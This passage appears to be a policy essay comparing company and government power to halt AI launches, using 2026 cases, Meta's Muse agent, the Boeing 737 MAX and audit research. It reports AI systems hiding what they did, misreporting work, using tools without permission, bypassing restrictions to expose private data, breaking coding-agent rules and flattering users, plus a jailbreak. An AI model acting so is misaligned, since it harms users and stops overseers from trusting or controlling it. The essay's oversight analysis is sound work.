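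His point about the threshold is fair, although Anthropic did not invent the figure and the EU uses it too. Congress could address his point by setting a higher threshold or by exempting small companies, as California does for its strictest duties. Anthropic may well gain from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, but that is a reason to check the bill's details, not to reject government testing.

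thezvi worries about the opposite problem. The main developers already test their models and use outside testers, so making this compulsory changes little unless a bad result has consequences. Amodei's power to block would supply one, if the law also defined a failing result.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours after Amodei's. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would agree on shared capability limits and raise them only as safeguards prove effective. But Parekh pointed out that the essay describes no role for government and no means of enforcement. A company that expected to lose the race by waiting could ignore the limit, and the others would then have little reason to keep to it.

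### A model that failed its own tests

Suppose a developer in California wants to launch a new agent in the United States and Europe in mid-December 2026. In the company's own tests, the agent sometimes hid what it had done and used tools without permission, and it did so more often than the previous model. The managers decide to launch it anyway. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after similar results, though releasing it would have carried little legal risk.

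| Authority | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Can test the model if the company agrees, and give advice | The same |
| US Commerce Department | Can require an export licence, if it can connect the danger to export law | The same, as it did with Fable 5 |
| California's attorney general | Has no power under SB 53 to stop the launch | Can seek up to $1 million per violation if the launch broke the company's framework |
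| New York | Has no power to stop the launch | Can penalise violations from 1 January 2027 |
| European Commission | Can ask for information | Can evaluate the model, request a restriction or recall, and fine the company for refusing |

CAISI might see the results first, but it could only try to persuade the company. Commerce could act within hours, but its legal case would be weak, because export law concerns foreign users and an agent that lies about its work also endangers American ones. If the developer were OpenAI and the board's safety committee had ordered a halt, California's attorney general could also go to court over the broken agreement.

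Under SB 53, he would need to find a rule in the company's framework that the launch broke. He might not find one, since these frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks and the failed tests concerned honesty. The company would not have to report the failures as a safety incident, because the law's definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. He might learn of the results only from the report the company published at launch.

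If the agent then misled customers, state attorneys general could sue under consumer protection law, as eight states did over ChatGPT in October, and ask a court to order changes. By then, people would have been using the agent for weeks or months.

The Commission would have the strongest case, because hiding actions and exceeding permissions both relate to loss of control, one of the risks the code covers. The company would also have to give the Commission a safety report on the model by the launch, or in some cases shortly afterwards. If the report showed that the company had ignored its own limit, the Commission could request a restriction. An ordinary investigation might still end only after the product had been replaced. In December the Commission was still assessing replies about incidents from the summer, whereas OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a newer version after eleven weeks.

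Anthropic's draft bill probably would not stop this launch either, because an evaluator would have to conclude that the agent could kill or injure dozens of people or cause $1 billion in damage. If the agent had only taken a colleague's password and left that out of its summary, Commerce would have no grounds to go to court.

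## What the cases share, and the case for company or government control

| Case and outcome | Who could say no | Evidence | Who could overrule them | Main cost | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019: delayed nine months | OpenAI | Forecast of misuse | No one outside | Researchers' access | Partly |
| First Claude, 2022: held back for months | Anthropic's chief executive | Fear of starting a race | No one outside | Perhaps billions in sales | No |
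| GPT-4 in India, 2022: not stopped | Joint safety board, on paper | None before launch | Microsoft went ahead anyway | None to the companies | Only years later |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023: blocked four weeks | Privacy regulator | Missing notices and age checks | Courts | Italian users' access | Yes |
| Cruise, 2023: driverless permits suspended, never restored | California DMV | Collision and incomplete account | Courts | Most of the business | Mostly |
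| Two unnamed OpenAI models, by May 2026: delayed | Safety and Security Committee | Unknown | Unclear | Unknown | No |
| GPT-4o update, 2025: withdrawn after five days | OpenAI's managers | Users' complaints | OpenAI's board | Harm to users before the rollback | Partly |
| Grok's image tool, 2026: partly withdrawn | xAI and several governments | Images posted in public | Courts | Harm to people pictured | Partly |
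| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: restricted four months | Anthropic | Measured hacking ability | No one outside | Part of Anthropic's lead | Partly |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026: disabled 18 days | Commerce Department | Jailbreak found by Amazon | Courts, but slowly | Customers' access | No |
| GPT-5.6, 2026: restricted 13 days | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Unpublished security concerns | OpenAI could have refused | Excluded customers' access | No |
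| GPT-6 Astra, 2026: delayed, then restricted | OpenAI's managers | Measured hacking ability | OpenAI's board | Unknown | Partly |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: blocked | OpenAI's managers | Internal tests of honesty and obedience | OpenAI's board | A few weeks' sales | No |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026: restricted two weeks | Google | Risk of misuse | No one outside | Little | Partly |
| Anthropic's newest models, 2026: still on hold | Anthropic | Weak misuse classifiers | No one outside | Unknown | No |

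### Companies stop models before launch, governments afterwards

The table has 14 stops, not counting the India launch, which nobody stopped. Nine came before general release and five after. Companies decided eight of the nine early stops themselves, and in the ninth OpenAI agreed to a White House request that had no legal force. Governments ordered three of the five later stops and put pressure on xAI in a fourth. No government in these cases forced a company to hold back a model that the public did not yet have. China's regulators can do that, but they don't publish their refusals.

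Outsiders raised the problem in all five of the later stops but only one of the early ones, mostly because users, journalists and rival researchers can't find faults in a model they have never used. A regulator that depends on outsiders will usually act after some harm has happened.

Few stops were permanent. By early December, Cruise's driverless permits, the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra had not come back. OpenAI gave customers another version in both of its cases, so only Cruise's passengers lost the service altogether. Most of the stops in 2026 were short. Of those that had ended and whose length is known, only the one on Mythos Preview lasted much longer than three weeks.

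Companies bore most of the losses when they held back their own best models, while government stops heavily affected customers, who had done nothing wrong. Officials lose little by being too cautious, and managers may lose little if their product harms a stranger. When a stop came late, the people already harmed suffered most, including the women in Grok's pictures and the pedestrian under the Cruise car.

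### The stops nobody hears about

These counts cover only the stops that became public, and companies usually choose which ones to disclose. A company looks responsible when it says a model was too powerful to release, but much worse if it admits it stopped a launch because its staff had trained the model carelessly.

Tech Trenches argues that the AI industry's warnings in 2026 all came close to a product launch or a fundraising event, though the author admits having no proof that the timing was deliberate. The leading companies launch products so often that many warnings would fall near a launch by chance. Companies also publish material that embarrasses them, which thezvi often finds in risk reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google.

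The missing number matters more than the motive. Suppose two companies each announce three stops in a year. One reviewed 10 models, found three dangerous and stopped all three. The other reviewed 60, 20 of them dangerous, and let 17 of the dangerous ones through. An outsider could not tell from the announcements which company was careful and which was reckless.

A company with an excellent review process might have no stops to announce, which can make the process look weaker than it is. A reviewer may persuade engineers to fix a fault before anyone sets a launch date, or a team may drop a project because it expects a refusal.

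Companies could solve much of this by publishing each year how many launches their reviewers considered, how many the reviewers delayed and how often managers overruled them. They would not need to name unreleased models. Regulators that approve products could publish the same figures, including refusals.

### Why Meta delayed Muse

Even when a company announces a delay, its stated reason needs checking. Meta has used the name Muse for both a family of AI models and an agent, launched on 8 September 2026, that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. A week after that launch, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a post that Meta had delayed Muse for several months "to focus on safety and security" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా*, 2026).

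News about Meta's earlier delays makes this hard to interpret. In March, The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* described a New York Times report that Meta had postponed Avocado from mid-March to at least May because it trailed the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing. In June, Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026) reported that Meta had also repeatedly postponed developers' access to a model called Muse Spark. A spokesperson said the company was testing it with partners, but the report gives no reason for the delay.

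Zuckerberg was probably talking about the agent. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company had delayed it in April to make it more secure. But Shah gave this explanation on launch day, about five months later, and NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* lists model performance among the minimum requirements the agent had to meet. The delay could have been for safety, quality or both. A reader who saw only the name Muse might also credit Meta with a safety delay for a model that was simply behind its rivals. The table therefore omits Muse.

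As a safeguard, Meta has a second agent monitor what Muse plans to do and sometimes make it ask for permission, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). But Meta employees were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. In one test, someone asked Muse to identify the toys in photographs of a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed that person's private iCloud photos.

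By November people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which employees said Muse had sent them bank balances that were not theirs. Another employee got a reminder about a private message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving Muse access to it. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

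Muse may have invented the bank balances, since it also made up information about purchases. Either way, Meta's own staff quickly found faults that remained after the extra months of work. Meta could support its explanation by publishing the agent's test results from April and September and the passing score.

### The case for company control

Zuckerberg used the Muse delay to argue that every AI company can and should set its own pace. Customers won't want agents that ignore their instructions, he wrote, and companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, similarly called safety an engineering problem and said market pressure would hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

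A company also knows its model better than anyone else. Before any customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's researchers found that it misreported its work, and a regulator would have had trouble finding this without their tests. Companies can act quickly, too. OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o in about a day, whereas Ofcom had made no provisional finding against X after nine months.

A company can also hold back a product because experienced testers feel uneasy, while a regulator needs grounds that will hold up in court. Laws take years to write and can be out of date by the time they take effect. In June, Amodei compared politicians dealing with AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

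Amodei also believes one careful company can improve the others, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. thezvi replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build more powerful models as well as safer ones. The harm from this outweighs the benefit if even the best company's safety practices fall far short of what is needed.

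The market argument works best when the customer is the person at risk and can see the fault. But ChatGPT users preferred a version that flattered them, and the women Grok undressed in images were often not the ones using it. Liability helps, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so once damages exceed that amount, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. thezvi calls liability a vital tool that is not enough on its own, and Amodei agrees.

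Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. While Anthropic was holding back new models that autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have had good safeguards for all four, but a company that waits loses customers whether or not its rivals are careless, and its managers will see the loss every week. Amodei has argued that the public could be at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

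Outsiders can't rely on a promise they can't check. Tech Trenches makes this point about Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model can help improve later ones, because Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt. The author, a programmer, compares the promise to written rules for an AI coding agent. One agent twice broke a rule written in capital letters, whereas a technical block would have stopped it.

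### The case for government control

A public authority doesn't earn money from a launch. It can also apply the same rule to every developer, so a careful company no longer loses customers by waiting, and it can punish anyone who breaks the rule. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) gives further reasons for government regulation: dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, safeguards are hard to maintain once people are using the model, and the same abilities can soon spread to other developers. The paper calls self-regulation an important first step, but argues that governments would need to enforce standards, possibly through licences.

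Officials have their own interests, though. A president may want his country to win a technological race, and a defence department may want a company to drop its objections to military uses. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei's November essay covers controlling AI at length but not controlling the officials who could shut it down. He has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but the unexplained order against Fable 5 is good evidence for his concern.

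The way to prevent arbitrary orders is to improve the procedure and widen the choice of remedies. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes several steps short of a shutdown, such as limiting who can use a model, how often they can use it or what it can do. It also recommends that developers warn customers in advance that such limits are possible. Customers with a backup plan would have lost less when Fable 5 went offline.

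Governments also lack expertise, partly because the best AI researchers can earn far more at the companies they would regulate. A government can hire specialists and use outside testers, but it will probably always know less about a new model than the people who trained it. So it makes sense for the company to test first and for officials to check the results.

Rules can protect the largest companies from competition. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic, after its share sale, can easily pay for government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long waiting period, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express applies his theory to Amodei's plans. A law could reduce this problem by covering only models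 with dangerous abilities and paying for small companies' tests, though it would still matter who helped write the thresholds.

No national regulator can control every developer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". The accusation makes China unlikely to adopt a similar rule at America's request. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator can punish the developer but can't recall the copies.

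The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leading country pauses and the other speeds up to catch it. In the model, this changes when the second country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The possibility that a rival will speed up is a serious objection to slowing training in one country. It is a weaker objection to a short delay before release, because the developer can keep working on its next model while it waits, though the delay still costs revenue that would have paid for research.

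Release rules are also easier to verify than rules on training. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing banned tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but allowed tests underground, which they could not. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. A public launch is visible to everyone, so a government can easily tell whether a company has ignored an order not to launch.

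### Too much regulation, or too little

Amodei's November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Some critics feared a powerful regulator, but others wanted a stronger one. Representative Greg Casar, co-sponsor of the bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, said slowing down was not enough, Common Dreams reported.

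thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify one that a determined company couldn't manipulate. A company could answer every question truthfully and still choose tests that its model would pass. An auditor would need the power to add tests.

People also disagreed about who should make the rules. In October, Anthropic was pitching a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November, Amodei argued in an essay that federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. Tech Trenches trusts the bill, which was written for congressional staff, more than the essay, which was written for the public. Anthropic had said in October that it would change the wording, so the difference may be a real change of policy, but a revised bill would be better evidence of that than an essay.

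Together, the cases favour giving a public authority the final power to stop a release, as long as the law limits how it can use that power. A law can fix the worst faults of the Fable 5 order by requiring a standard, published reasons and a quick appeal. A company has no similar way to fix the main weakness of its own promises, which is that it can change them when they become expensive.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

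Amodei modeled his June proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

Software called MCAS played a central part in both crashes. It pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without making sure that all the relevant FAA staff knew. The company also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

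The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft itself, so US law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Boeing was therefore paying some of the people who checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported undue pressure, according to a House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes.

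Boeing also had a financial reason to make the changes look small. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training before flying the new model.

Certification can still be useful. Flying has become very safe under a system that relies on manufacturers' staff, and the FAA was able to ground the 737 MAX for 20 months. But it acted two days after China did, and its earlier approval had wrongly reassured airlines and passengers. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who check aircraft on its behalf, and outlawed interference with their work.

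An AI regulator could easily end up in the same position. It might have to rely on a company's engineers to run the tests on the company's computers, and the model could change before launch. A permit should apply only to the version the regulator tested, and a significant change should require another check. The regulator should also run some tests itself, without telling the company which ones.

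### Who pays the checker

Hiring outside auditors doesn't solve the problem if they depend on the company for work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that under this system, auditors often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

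The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much simpler than judging an AI model, but AI auditors have the same incentive to please a client as factory auditors do.

Embedded evaluators could have this problem too. Under Amodei's September plan, they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. He compared them to supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). But a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, while METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

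The evaluators would still be useful. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check how a company trains and deploys its models as well as the finished products. They might learn of a skipped review before a launch rather than years later in court. After comparing audits in finance, health and environmental protection, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and colleagues concluded in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable. Someone also has to choose the auditors, protect their access and act on what they find.

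### Six features of a working gate

Some features matter whether a company committee or a public agency makes the decision:

1. The people who can say no should not gain from the launch or fear for their jobs if they stop it. Company reviewers should report to directors who do not also run the business. A public agency should have protection from political orders about individual companies, and outside testers should get their fees from a common fund.
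2. Reviewers need the evidence before they decide, including failed tests, objections from staff and access to the exact version that the company wants to release. They should be able to run their own tests and wait for the results.
3. The product should stay technically locked until the reviewers approve it, including for small trials and launches by business partners. After launch, the developer needs a tested way to limit or withdraw access. If it plans to publish the model's weights, the review has to be stricter.
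4. Whoever makes the decision should publish the reasons, the standard and the date, and say who decided. They can leave out details that would help an attacker and release them once the danger has passed. This should apply to approvals as well as stops.
5. A developer should be able to challenge a stop before someone who did not order it, with a decision due in days, while an urgent restriction stays in force. Reviewers should have the same chance to appeal to the board or the regulator if a manager overrules them.
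6. Going around the gate should cost more than waiting, so the penalty should rise with revenue. It should also reach managers who hide evidence or knowingly release a product without approval.
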